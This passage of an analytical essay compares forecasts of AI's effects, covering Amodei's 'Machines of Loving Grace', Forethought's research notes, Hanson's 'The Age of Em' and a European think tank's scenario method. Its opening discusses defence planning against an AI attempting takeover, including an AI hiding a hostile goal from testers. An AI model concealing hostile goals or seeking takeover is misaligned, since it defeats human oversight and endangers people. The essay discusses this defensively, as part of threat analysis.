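The two participants under AGI Ruin reached similar positions. The first wanted to introduce strange beliefs gently, with a warning to expect stranger things from something much smarter than people. The second advised writers to at least mention nanotechnology if they expect it to matter, even when the argument doesn't need it. A sentence or two about nanotechnology would satisfy both. It might put off a few readers, but the main argument would still hold for anyone who ignored it.

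### Planning against the modest version

A planner needs to know which attacks are likely as well as whether an attack is possible. Suppose an official thinks that an AI attempting a takeover would use existing tools 30% of the time and a new invention 70% of the time. A defence that stops 90% of the first kind of attack and 10% of the second will stop

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, or 34% of them.

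An official who had read only about the first kind would expect it to stop 90%.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise about this kind of crisis. Participants gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, stronger critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. These are sensible precautions against an AI that attacks through existing networks, but stronger power grids would do much less against machines that spread through the air and don't need the grid.

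Measures that work before an AI chooses a weapon are less sensitive to this uncertainty. Two of RAND's four requirements, a hostile goal and the ability to hide it, apply to almost any deliberate takeover. If developers can detect hostile goals during testing, they don't need to guess whether the AI would have used drones, disease or nanotechnology. Limits on computing power also work against both versions, though less reliably against the stronger one, since a superintelligence might need few copies of itself.

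However, planning only for the stronger version would also be a mistake. If Karnofsky is right, the danger begins once there are enough human-level systems, and a government that waited for signs of superintelligence or nanotechnology could start preparing too late.

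## Machines of Loving Grace: speeding up the expected course of science

Someone arguing that AI could take over needs only one route that works, but someone forecasting AI's benefits has to name the inventions people will get and roughly when. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, attempted such a forecast in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024). He asked what human scientists would probably achieve over the next 50 to 100 years without AI, and how much sooner it could happen with AI, rather than trying to guess what a superhuman mind might think of.

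"Machines of Loving Grace" includes an invention if human researchers would probably reach it this century anyway, so AI changes only when it arrives. The forecast is hopeful because Amodei describes a world in which everything goes right. He says he means the predictions sincerely but expects many of the details to be wrong.

### What intelligence cannot hurry

Amodei assumes what he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments. It runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His predictions cover the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI exists.

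He doubts that such an AI would transform the world in days, and equally that it would make little difference. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. He lists what might run short:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
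- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. If small errors double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days.
- Laws, habits and institutions slow things down. His examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight, which work but which regulation or misplaced fear has held back.
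- Nothing can break physical laws, such as the limit on the speed of light.

"Machines of Loving Grace" treats physical laws as the only absolute limit on how much AI can speed up science. Given time, AI could work around other limits by replacing some animal experiments with experiments on cells, building a bigger particle accelerator, or helping to improve the clinical trial system.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists have known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took them another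 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

These examples are all successes, so they don't show how many equally clever projects failed. CRISPR may also have taken so long partly because biologists needed enough sequenced genomes to work out what it did. Amodei gets his figure of 5 to 10 years by assuming that nearly everything else in biology follows from the major discoveries. If major discoveries instead drive half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, a tenfold speed-up in discoveries raises the overall pace only 5.5 times, and 50 to 100 years of progress would take 9 to 18 years.

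### Which inventions come within ten years

His main predictions for biology and neuroscience are these:

| Within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | Why he thinks science is heading there | What he leaves in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease | Twentieth-century progress; mRNA vaccines | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains |
| Cancer deaths and cases down by 95% or more | Death rates already falling about 2% a year | Some rare, difficult cancers |
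| Prevention and cure of most genetic disease | Embryo screening; safer successors to CRISPR | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's disease | Better tools for finding the cause | Reversing existing damage |
| Human lifespan doubled to about 150 | Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century | Whether anyone would know it yet |
| Cures for most mental illness | New drugs, neural measurement, computational models and behavioural treatments | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure |

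Amodei's cancer prediction goes further than the trend he cites. If the death rate falls by 2% a year, it will be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100, and the predicted 95% fall will take about 148 years. New tools might well make the decline steeper, but then the forecast depends on more than speeding up ordinary progress.

The lifespan prediction has a similar problem. Amodei acknowledges that the twentieth century's gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, whereas a lifespan of 150 requires slowing ageing. He defends the extrapolation by arguing that smooth trends always combine very different causes. But saving children raised the average age at death without raising the maximum much, and the longest documented human life lasted 122 years. His stronger evidence is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and some turtles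 live for 200 years.

He also includes a form of human intelligence enhancement, which AI 2040 left out. He thinks it is probably possible to improve cognitive functions "across the board", and he mentions drugs, light stimulation and magnetic fields as ways to adjust brain function. He doesn't say how large the improvement would be. A gain of three IQ points would fulfil the prediction, so it doesn't settle the dispute over gains of 45 points or more. He is much less certain about restructuring an adult brain, perhaps by returning it to a more flexible state, but he leans optimistic.

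Mind uploading is the only technology Amodei considers and explicitly excludes. He thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles probably put it beyond his ten-year window.

### The part that stays slow

Suppose a technology is 60 years away at the ordinary pace, and AI makes research ten times as fast. If the 60 years include 8 years of trials that nobody can shorten, only the other 52 years shrink:

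(60 − 8) ÷ 10 + 8 = 13.2 years.

Without the trials, the technology would arrive in 6 years. The date depends heavily on how much of the work has to stay slow:

| Years that AI cannot shorten | Arrival if the rest goes 10 times as fast | Arrival if the rest goes 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 2 | 7.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 4 | 9.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 8 | 13.2 years | 8.5 years |
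| 20 | 24.0 years | 20.4 years |

A tenfold speed-up brings an invention from a century away to a decade away only if every step can be sped up. An invention that needs 8 years of trials that can't be shortened arrives within ten years only if it was originally at most 28 years away, because the other 20 years of work then take two.

A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei addresses this in a footnote to the essay, where he says that AI will probably keep improving itself, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other things will limit the pace of research. The table partly supports him. If trials take 8 years, making the rest of the research another ten times faster saves less than five years. However, a much smarter AI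 might also find ways to shorten the trials, which would save far more time.

Amodei thinks that many clinical trials are slow because most new drugs barely work. Researchers need a huge study to detect a small benefit, since halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients required. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been possible. He expects very effective drugs to take about a year from start to finish, and he expects researchers to need a few tries.

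If the technology in the example needs three consecutive one-year trials, it arrives in 8.7 years. A vaccine trial during a pandemic gives quick results because many participants are soon exposed to the virus, but it might take ten years to see whether a drug against ageing worked. Three trials of that length would push the date to 33 years. Amodei therefore hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing, so that researchers can judge a drug without waiting for people to grow old. His prediction about lifespan depends on finding them, and he admits that even if scientists had doubled the human lifespan within his window, they might not know it yet.

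The evidence of recent AI progress is mostly about thinking rather than physical experiments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his follow-up essay of January 2026, Amodei cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. METR's tests consist mainly of programming and other computer tasks. An AI system could do far better on them without making a cell culture grow any faster, so a forecaster can't use the results to decide which row of the table to use.

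The same arithmetic explains why, in the 2024 essay, Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year but is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. If the unavoidable waits add up to five years, 100 years of progress cannot fit into one. If the waits still add up to five years for 1,000 years of progress, a 200-fold speed-up of the remaining work would fit it into ten. That second condition is doubtful because later discoveries build on earlier ones, so 1,000 years of progress would probably contain many more rounds of waiting than 100.

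His reason for leaving out mind uploading is harder to check, because he doesn't say how long human scientists would take without AI. The Allen Institute's estimate for emulating a human brain was probably a few decades. If that means 40 years, speeding up all the work tenfold would bring uploading in 4 years, well inside his window. For uploading to fall outside it, nearly seven years of the work would have to be impossible to speed up. This is believable, since somebody has to prepare and image the tissue and then test whether the copies work. But anti-ageing drugs also require long waits, and he assumes that scientists will find a way around those.

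### Science fiction as a question of tone

Amodei also avoids some subjects because they carry what he calls "sci-fi" baggage. He thinks the small community that discusses radical AI futures often does so in a science-fiction tone, with uploaded minds, space exploration and cyberpunk, which makes other people take the claims less seriously. He also objects that this tone brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable and how society will handle its problems. He says the issue isn't whether the technologies are possible or likely.

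The objection to hidden assumptions is reasonable, though a story about medicine has them too. Amodei's account of a good future includes a coalition of democracies that uses AI to gain military superiority, and he accepts that not everyone will share the values behind it. He states these assumptions openly, and a writer could do the same in a story with uploaded minds.

Amodei leaves out uploading because he expects it to arrive too late, a reason he keeps separate from his argument about tone. For other technologies, readers can't tell whether he left them out because of timing or tone. He mentions space exploration only as an example of the tone, and he never mentions molecular nanotechnology. He chose the subjects he thought had the greatest potential to improve human life directly, so omitting these two technologies isn't a forecast about when they will arrive.

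In a footnote, Amodei predicts that a minority of readers will find his vision tame, and tells them to "touch grass" (reconnect with ordinary life). He thinks tame is good because the pace he describes is probably close to the most society can absorb without extreme turbulence. That may be a reason to want slower change, but it isn't evidence that change will be slow. In another footnote, he admits that he breaks his own rule by ending the essay with a science fiction novel, and calls the genre one of the few sources of expansive thought experiments about the future.

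Kokotajlo and Lifland call the essay commendable in a footnote to AI 2027, but point out that many things that once sounded like science fiction have become real over the past decade. They think the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as respectable, moves just fast enough to stay slightly ahead of what already exists. They expect important people to keep dismissing bolder predictions even once the country of geniuses exists.

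This reply exposes a weakness in choosing technologies by how they sound. An author who did so would leave out an invention one year and include it a few years later, even if nobody had learned anything new about whether it would work. The reply doesn't refute Amodei, who never claimed that strange technologies were impossible. Fast progress in AI also doesn't show that nanotechnology or uploading will come quickly, since software experiments are far easier to repeat than animal studies.

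Amodei's January 2026 essay is about the dangers of AI and how to reduce them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. As in his 2024 essay, he starts from AI itself as the speculative technology, and the thought experiment doesn't depend on any particular further invention. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. The shift to dangers could still justify choosing different technologies, because a warning may need to cover an invention that is unlikely to arrive.

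### A century of research in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, applies the same method to technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 being made within ten years. The first Moon landing would come less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. They then ask readers to imagine everything they would expect by 2125 arriving within ten years too.

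Their estimate of the speed-up is based on how fast research effort grows. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. At these rates, the number of AI researchers would grow 25-fold a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that ten times as much research produces less than ten times as much progress, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones and people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. They calculate that for a century of progress to happen in a decade, research effort must grow at least 600-fold in that time. A rough check gives a similar answer. If human research effort grew 4% a year, it would be about 50 times larger after a century, and doing the work ten times as fast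 would raise the required increase to around 500-fold.

| Growth in research effort over ten years | Factor |
|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress | 600 or more |
| Needed after their allowance for slow experiments and scarce equipment | 10,000 |
| Their conservative estimate once AI matches human researchers | 10 million |
| Their aggressive estimate | 100 trillion |

The paper later gives the conservative estimate as ten billion, which doesn't match the growth rates in its table. The correct figure, ten million, is still a thousand times more than needed.

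The allowance for slow experiments is the weakest step. MacAskill and Moorhouse round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten, as if more thinking could always make up for waiting. More thinking can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for eight years. It can often make up for waiting in other cases, because AI systems could reanalyse old data, run simulations and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the best experiments. They could also build robots to run more experiments at once.

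They also argue that slow fields don't prevent a century of progress overall. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could make up the difference. This is a good argument about average progress, but a scenario writer has to decide about particular inventions. If that century of progress were mostly in mathematics, people in 2040 would still have the medicine of 2030.

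On that basis, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They are much less worried than Amodei about sounding like science fiction, and expect such rapid progress to bring issues that sound like science fiction into the near term. Their list of possible challenges includes insect-sized drones, digital minds, brain-computer interfaces that fix a person's beliefs, and atomically precise manufacturing.

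MacAskill and Moorhouse don't give every item on the list equal weight. They expect nanotechnology to come late in the period of rapid progress, when people could ask superintelligent AI for help with it. They see limited value in preparing now, though they want at least a few people to become experts in it. So a technology can be likely enough to include in a forecast but come too late to matter much for current plans.

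### From robot factories to nanotechnology

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect the physical economy to start growing rapidly later than AI research does, because physical tasks are harder to automate than mental ones. They also expect it to grow more slowly at first, because building robots takes longer than copying software. They divide the growth into three stages.

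In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers through phones and sensors. Better workers could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual work could double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and factories produce more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time from US manufacturing, which in 2022 used $5.4 trillion of capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value. (The note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. They think AI could cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

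This is close to AI 2027's figure, which came from comparing a car factory's output with its weight. The new estimate is somewhat better because it covers the whole manufacturing sector, including makers of steel, glass and chips. It still leaves out mines and power stations, and it counts food and clothing factories, which can't produce machines.

The growth then accelerates as manufacturers gain experience. From studies of other industries, Forethought estimates that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the number of robots would double in under a week after the growth rate had doubled six times:

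| Doublings of the robot population before growth doubles in speed | Time until robots double in under a week | Growth in robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 64-fold |
| 3 | 6 years | about 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 10 years | about 1 billion-fold |

These dates assume that the pattern continues until robots are 64 times as easy to make as they were at the start. Like AI 2027, Davidson and Hadshar support such speeds with examples from biology, but they choose animals with brains because a machine that rebuilds an economy has to do more than copy itself. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

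Nanotechnology is the third stage. Factories full of large machines eventually reach a limit on how fast they can build things. Smaller objects are faster to build, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can absorb material more quickly, so manufacturers would keep making their machines smaller. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, calls this stage by a narrower term, atomically precise manufacturing. The argument for ever smaller machines doesn't require atomic precision, since a machine the size of a fruit fly would already gain a lot of speed.

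A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that the list should include "biorobots", large machines made of living tissue. Small fly-like creatures could multiply within days and then merge into bigger ones, much as a caterpillar's body turns into a butterfly's. The commenter thought this would probably be easier than nanotechnology. Nobody has built anything like a biorobot, but if the commenter is right, very fast growth could begin without nanotechnology.

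Davidson and Hadshar give no date for the third stage, and they allow that AI might develop nanotechnology early, before the robot factories have grown much. On their main account, a story can reasonably leave nanotechnology out if it ends three years after the first fully automated factories, but one that continues for another twenty years would need a reason why manufacturers stopped making their machines smaller.

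## The Age of Em: one speculative technology at a time

Amodei and the Forethought researchers had to judge many inventions because AI speeds up many fields at once in their scenarios. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) considered almost no speculative technology except brain emulations, which he calls ems. He assumed that ems become cheap before any other AI can do most human work, and he worked out what kind of society would follow.

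Hanson described three kinds of futurism when speaking about *The Age of Em*. A forecaster can project current trends, work out when a new technology will arrive, or suppose that a disruptive technology has arrived and ask how it would change everything else. He takes the third approach in the book. He applies findings that most experts in physics, economics and other fields accept, and when he has to choose a number or a condition, he picks the most likely or the simplest. For example, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

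### Why he chose emulation and held back its rivals

Hanson counts the arrival of humans, farming and industry as the three most disruptive transitions so far. At a seminar reported by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he said AI was a good guess for the source of the next one.

Hanson expected the first human-level AI to be a copy of the brain because he thought other kinds of AI were much further off. According to *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) by Scott Alexander, who later helped write AI 2027, Hanson had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their specialities had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson guessed that emulation would take roughly a century, so he assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human level when the first ems appeared.

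He also assumed that people would still understand brains too poorly to make more than small adjustments to an em's mind. Otherwise, engineers might soon redesign ems so thoroughly that research on human workers would no longer apply to them.

Hanson's chapter summaries don't mention molecular nanotechnology, and his growth estimates start from present-day factories, so the scenario doesn't depend on it. But he includes other advances that he can derive from known physics, including computers that save energy by running calculations reversibly and robot bodies a millimetre tall. Nobody has built either in the form he describes, so his limit of one speculative technology is less strict than it first appears.

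Hanson wrote that he expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do. If the analysis is useful only when the assumptions hold, these figures imply that he gave them about a one in three chance. So he presented the book's scenario as a serious possibility without claiming it was the most likely future.

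### From cheap copies to low wages

Hanson's argument about wages shows how much he can infer from a single technology. Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer earns $100,000 a year and that running one em at human speed costs $10,000 a year in hardware, energy and cooling. An em who does this job has $90,000 left over, so it has a strong reason to copy itself. The copy starts with all its skills and can offer to work for slightly less. Other ems do the same, and wages keep falling until another copy would barely earn enough to cover its running costs.

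Hanson estimates that nearly all wages will have fallen to at most about four times running costs once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. In the example, that means at most $40,000. Most people might refuse to be copied on such terms, but copies of a few willing and able people could fill millions of jobs. Governments could stop the fall in wages by restricting copying, but Hanson thinks this would take strong worldwide coordination and surveillance. Humans would no longer earn wages and would have to live on their investments.

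Low wages then shape the rest of em life. Ems work perhaps 12 hours a day, and most are temporary copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and ends when the task is finished. Each copy starts out rested, so nobody has to pay for its sleep, which Hanson thinks cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Retirement is cheap because an em's running costs fall in proportion to its speed. In Slate Star Codex's example, an em with $10 in savings can't afford the $100 a year that living at full speed costs. At a thousandth of the speed, it needs only 10 cents a year, which its savings earn at 1% interest.

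The economy also grows faster because factories can now make workers as quickly as they make machines. Hanson cites a 3D printer that can print about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, the printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. He also extrapolates from history. The growth rate jumped more than fiftyfold when farming began and again with industry. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so another such jump would cut the doubling time to less than four months. Hanson settles on one month, which would make the economy grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

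That figure is much less well supported than the argument about wages. Two earlier jumps are a small sample, and a printer doesn't make its own raw materials. Hanson also estimates that factories can make machines equivalent to their own in one to three months, far less than Forethought's estimate of two years for US manufacturing as a whole.

This chain of reasoning would be much harder to follow in a world with several new inventions. If other AI could do the same jobs more cheaply, nobody would hire an em, and the argument would fail at its first step. Hanson only briefly discusses variations, including faster AI progress and laws against copying. Considering several together would require a method such as cross-impact analysis, in which forecasters estimate how each development changes the chances of the others.

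### A thousand years of thought in one year

A typical em thinks roughly 1,000 times as fast as a human. Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two by the calendar, so its inhabitants would experience one or two thousand years. It seems odd that they would go that long without inventing the technologies he leaves out.

By Hanson's own figures, AI research would still be 50 to 75% short of human level when ems arrived, leaving 100 to 300 years of work at the old pace. Ems could finish that work in five to sixteen weeks if its pace depended only on the speed of thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, commented under Alexander's review that real superintelligent AI would follow after two years of ems, and that this made Hanson's scenario "very incomplete".

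Hanson denies that fast thinking adds much to growth. An em running at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as 1,000 ems at normal speed, so an employer gets no more work for its money. Training and testing AI systems also takes computer time, which a faster researcher can't shorten. But money and hardware would also grow enormously, and within a few years there would be trillions of ems. Hanson accepts that human-level AI software will appear after the em economy has doubled many times, and if the economy doubles every month, a dozen doublings take a year.

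Hanson's scenario delays other AI only briefly in human time, and he admits that he can say little about what follows the em era. This hardly matters for ems, whose era lasts for many of their lifetimes, but it means the book leaves out most of what a human reader would want to know about life ten years after the first em.

Alexander also doubts that ems would stay human for long, because researchers could test changes on thousands of copies and restore any that went wrong. He expects employers to give ems something like permanent, perfectly targeted stimulants, or to control their feelings of reward directly, until they could think only about work. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that this underestimates how useful ordinary human habits are. Breaks make even highly motivated workers more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and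 love and sex help people form alliances. This is a good reason to expect the first ems to resemble people, but it is less convincing for later ones, because all the evidence comes from workers whose brains nobody could edit.

Hanson applied a different standard to one rival scenario, in which an AI rapidly improves itself and takes over the world. He dismissed it as resembling "a super-villain comic book plot". Alexander pointed out that Hanson's own scenario, a civilisation of copied minds that comes and goes within two years, sounds at least as strange. Excluding ideas for their strangeness would therefore have ruled out Hanson's scenario as well.

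### Caplan's five pages

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, writing for the economics website Econlib (2016), accepted the premise of cheap emulation for the sake of argument but disputed the conclusions Hanson drew from it. He asked why employers who can copy anyone wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, he argued, most of the social detail in The Age of Em would be roughly the opposite of what would happen.

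Caplan estimated that at least 90% of the details in *The Age of Em* would be wrong if employers copied such people and kept them as slaves. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan lowered his figure to 80%. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan picked out 23 claims. Hanson set aside four that he thought Caplan had misread or hadn't really disputed, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63%. Six of those came from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots, and without it he would have rejected just under a third of the 19.

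Five pages are a small sample, and both men were judging their own dispute, but the count shows a weakness in the book. Its claims about em friendships, personalities and excuses all depend on whom employers copy, so a mistake about that would undermine all of them. Hanson's best evidence is that the most productive people today are not robot-like, and Caplan cited no research to the contrary. But research on existing workers doesn't settle whom employers would copy, because today's employers can't choose from everyone alive and then copy their favourite a million times.

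Hanson's argument about wages gives him a good reply on slavery, because if an em earns little more than it costs to run, its owner gains little by keeping the wage. Caplan argued in a second Econlib (2016) post that owners could test a few dozen copies under extreme threats, learn what they were capable of, and punish any later copy that did less. Hanson answered that threats of pain work mainly for routine physical labour. The blogger Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements in Hanson's summary of the history of slavery were "simply wrong". When an author applies the accepted findings of dozens of fields, specialists will often find mistakes.

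Caplan found the claim that the economy would double every month the craziest in the book. He argued that zoning laws, scarce resources and any task that ems did badly would slow growth, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. People did eventually overcome those obstacles, but not necessarily quickly, and the book's forecast requires overcoming them fast enough for the economy to double every month. Hanson's reply is a strong argument against Caplan's near-certainty that growth will stay slow, but it doesn't support any particular growth rate.

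### Which technology is ahead

Alexander's main complaint in 2016 was about the order in which emulation and human-level AI would arrive. Hanson set aside surveys in which AI researchers predicted human-level AI in less than 50 years, and relied instead on his informal conversations. For emulation, he relied on optimistic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, didn't ask any neuroscientists when it would arrive. Alexander added that engineers usually succeed without copying biology, as with cars and aeroplanes. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) likewise describes the assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand as one of the most uncertain.

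Hanson says emulation needs fast computers, detailed brain scans and good models of brain cells. The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues shows very uneven progress on them:

- **Computers:** A simulation of a mouse brain with simplified neurons would need one to two terabytes of memory, as much as four to seven leading AI chips hold. The connections between chips are a further bottleneck. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, with much simpler biology.
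- **Scans:** The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. A human sample of the same size is about 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.
- **Cell models:** Nobody can yet work out reliably from a brain's structure how it behaves. Researchers have recorded about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain at once, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes, but only about 1% of a mouse's neurons.

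Cell models therefore look likely to come last, after the computers and scans. Hanson thought this order would surprise the world and give a few leaders a large advantage, because the computers and scans would already exist when somebody got the cell models to work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

The virtual fly that Eon Systems showed in March 2026 didn't change this. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain model sends a few signals to separate controllers, which had learned to walk by imitating real flies. The company chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and the model largely lacks learning and hormones. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that, soon afterwards, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University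 of Washington trained a system containing a worm's wiring to walk in a virtual fly's body. Walking is therefore weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes a stricter test, in which the model's neurons must fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, even when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

AI that isn't based on brain emulation has progressed much faster. METR's estimate of a four-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 leaves out much of human work, but it is hard to reconcile with the field needing another two to four centuries to reach human level. This kind of AI will probably reach human level before ems exist, unless its progress stalls for decades. It may then help people build ems, but cheaper workers would already exist by then.

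This should lower Hanson's 10% estimate of the chance that his book's analysis will be useful. For example, if the chance that ems come first is now 5%, and the analysis is still useful in 30% of those cases, it is useful in 1.5% of futures.

### What carries over to other AI

Some of Hanson's conclusions depend only on workers being cheap to copy, and others depend on those workers having human brains.

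| Conclusion | What it depends on | Does it hold for other AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall towards the cost of running a worker | Cheap copying and competition | Yes, for work the AI can do |
| The economy grows much faster | Factories that can make workers | Probably, but the rate is uncertain |
| Workers 1,000 times faster than humans have to be within 15 km to meet comfortably | Signal delays and human reaction times | Only if the AI needs equally quick replies |
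| Workers rest, and retire after a few centuries of experience | Brains that tire and become inflexible | No |
| Copies of one person form clans, marry and practise religion | Human psychology | No |

Hanson himself says in *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that standard growth models can predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for human labour. Those substitutes could be robots run by any capable AI. AI 2027 and Forethought used their factory estimates to try to work out how fast such robots could multiply.

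The argument about wages would change if only two or three companies owned AI systems that could do a job. Hanson's ems compete because about 1,000 different people have been scanned and each can offer copies, but these few companies might keep the price well above the running cost. Human workers would still lose bargaining power, since nobody would pay them more than the AI's price for the same work, but more of the gains would go to the companies.

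## Scenario sets built by formal methods

Hanson limited his book to one main invention, and AI 2027 was written by people who disagreed about which inventions to include. Institutions that advise governments often prefer a written procedure, so that outsiders can check how they chose. They also tend to publish several scenarios together, because a government has to prepare for more than one future.

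Between August 2024 and April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a formal method to build five scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes them.

### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The team started with 25 developments that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research. It narrowed them to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question:

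- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a reliable way to keep an AI system's goals in line with its developer's, even when people can no longer check its work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
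- Can anyone download a very large AI model?
- Have the US and China both started big national projects to beat each other?
- Have at least 20 countries, including the US and China, agreed to binding limits on AI development?

In morphological analysis, forecasters list every combination of answers to a set of questions and then discard the bad ones. Nine yes-or-no questions, for example, have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The Centre for Future Generations checked answers in pairs and triplets and removed the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out a US–China race in a world where AI can't speed up AI research, because governments would probably not give AI such a high priority in that world.

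A rule that forbids one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of the 512. Four such rules about separate pairs would leave 162, so a few judgements about which answers are compatible have a large effect on the final set. The team grouped the remaining combinations into ten main stories and reworked these after comments from about 20 experts.

| Scenario | What happens to AI | How it can end | Yearly growth of the largest training run, at first |
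|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Good training data runs short and agents stay unreliable | Cheap, useful AI for everyone, or a wave of automated hacking | 2.5-fold |
| Big AI | Capable agents still need human oversight, and a few American companies dominate | Digital workers drive growth, or companies become too powerful for governments to challenge | 3-fold |
| Diplomacy | Progress is fast until a major AI incident slows it | Controlled progress, or a pause that competition undermines | 3.25-fold |
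| Arms Race | The US and China compete through state-backed projects | War, or a long standoff | 3.25-fold |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research and superintelligence arrives | One of the endings has development spread across many countries | 3.5-fold |

Özcan and colleagues also plot the scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated development is, and describe the positions as approximate. The axes help readers compare the finished scenarios, but the team didn't use them to generate the set. It used morphological analysis for that because the method can handle more than two dimensions.

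### Where other inventions drop out

None of the nine questions is about whether nanotechnology, brain emulation or human intelligence enhancement will arrive, and the published lists of rejected developments don't include these technologies either. The rejected developments include a global recession, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, job losses and public hostility to AI.

The Centre for Future Generations wanted the core questions of its scenarios to be as independent of each other as possible, so it rejected developments that mostly follow from others. For example, it left out a decisive strategic advantage, in which AI can undermine nuclear deterrence (for instance through much better missile defence), because superintelligence would probably lead to it anyway. By the same reasoning, any invention that AI produces follows from AI progress and doesn't need its own question.

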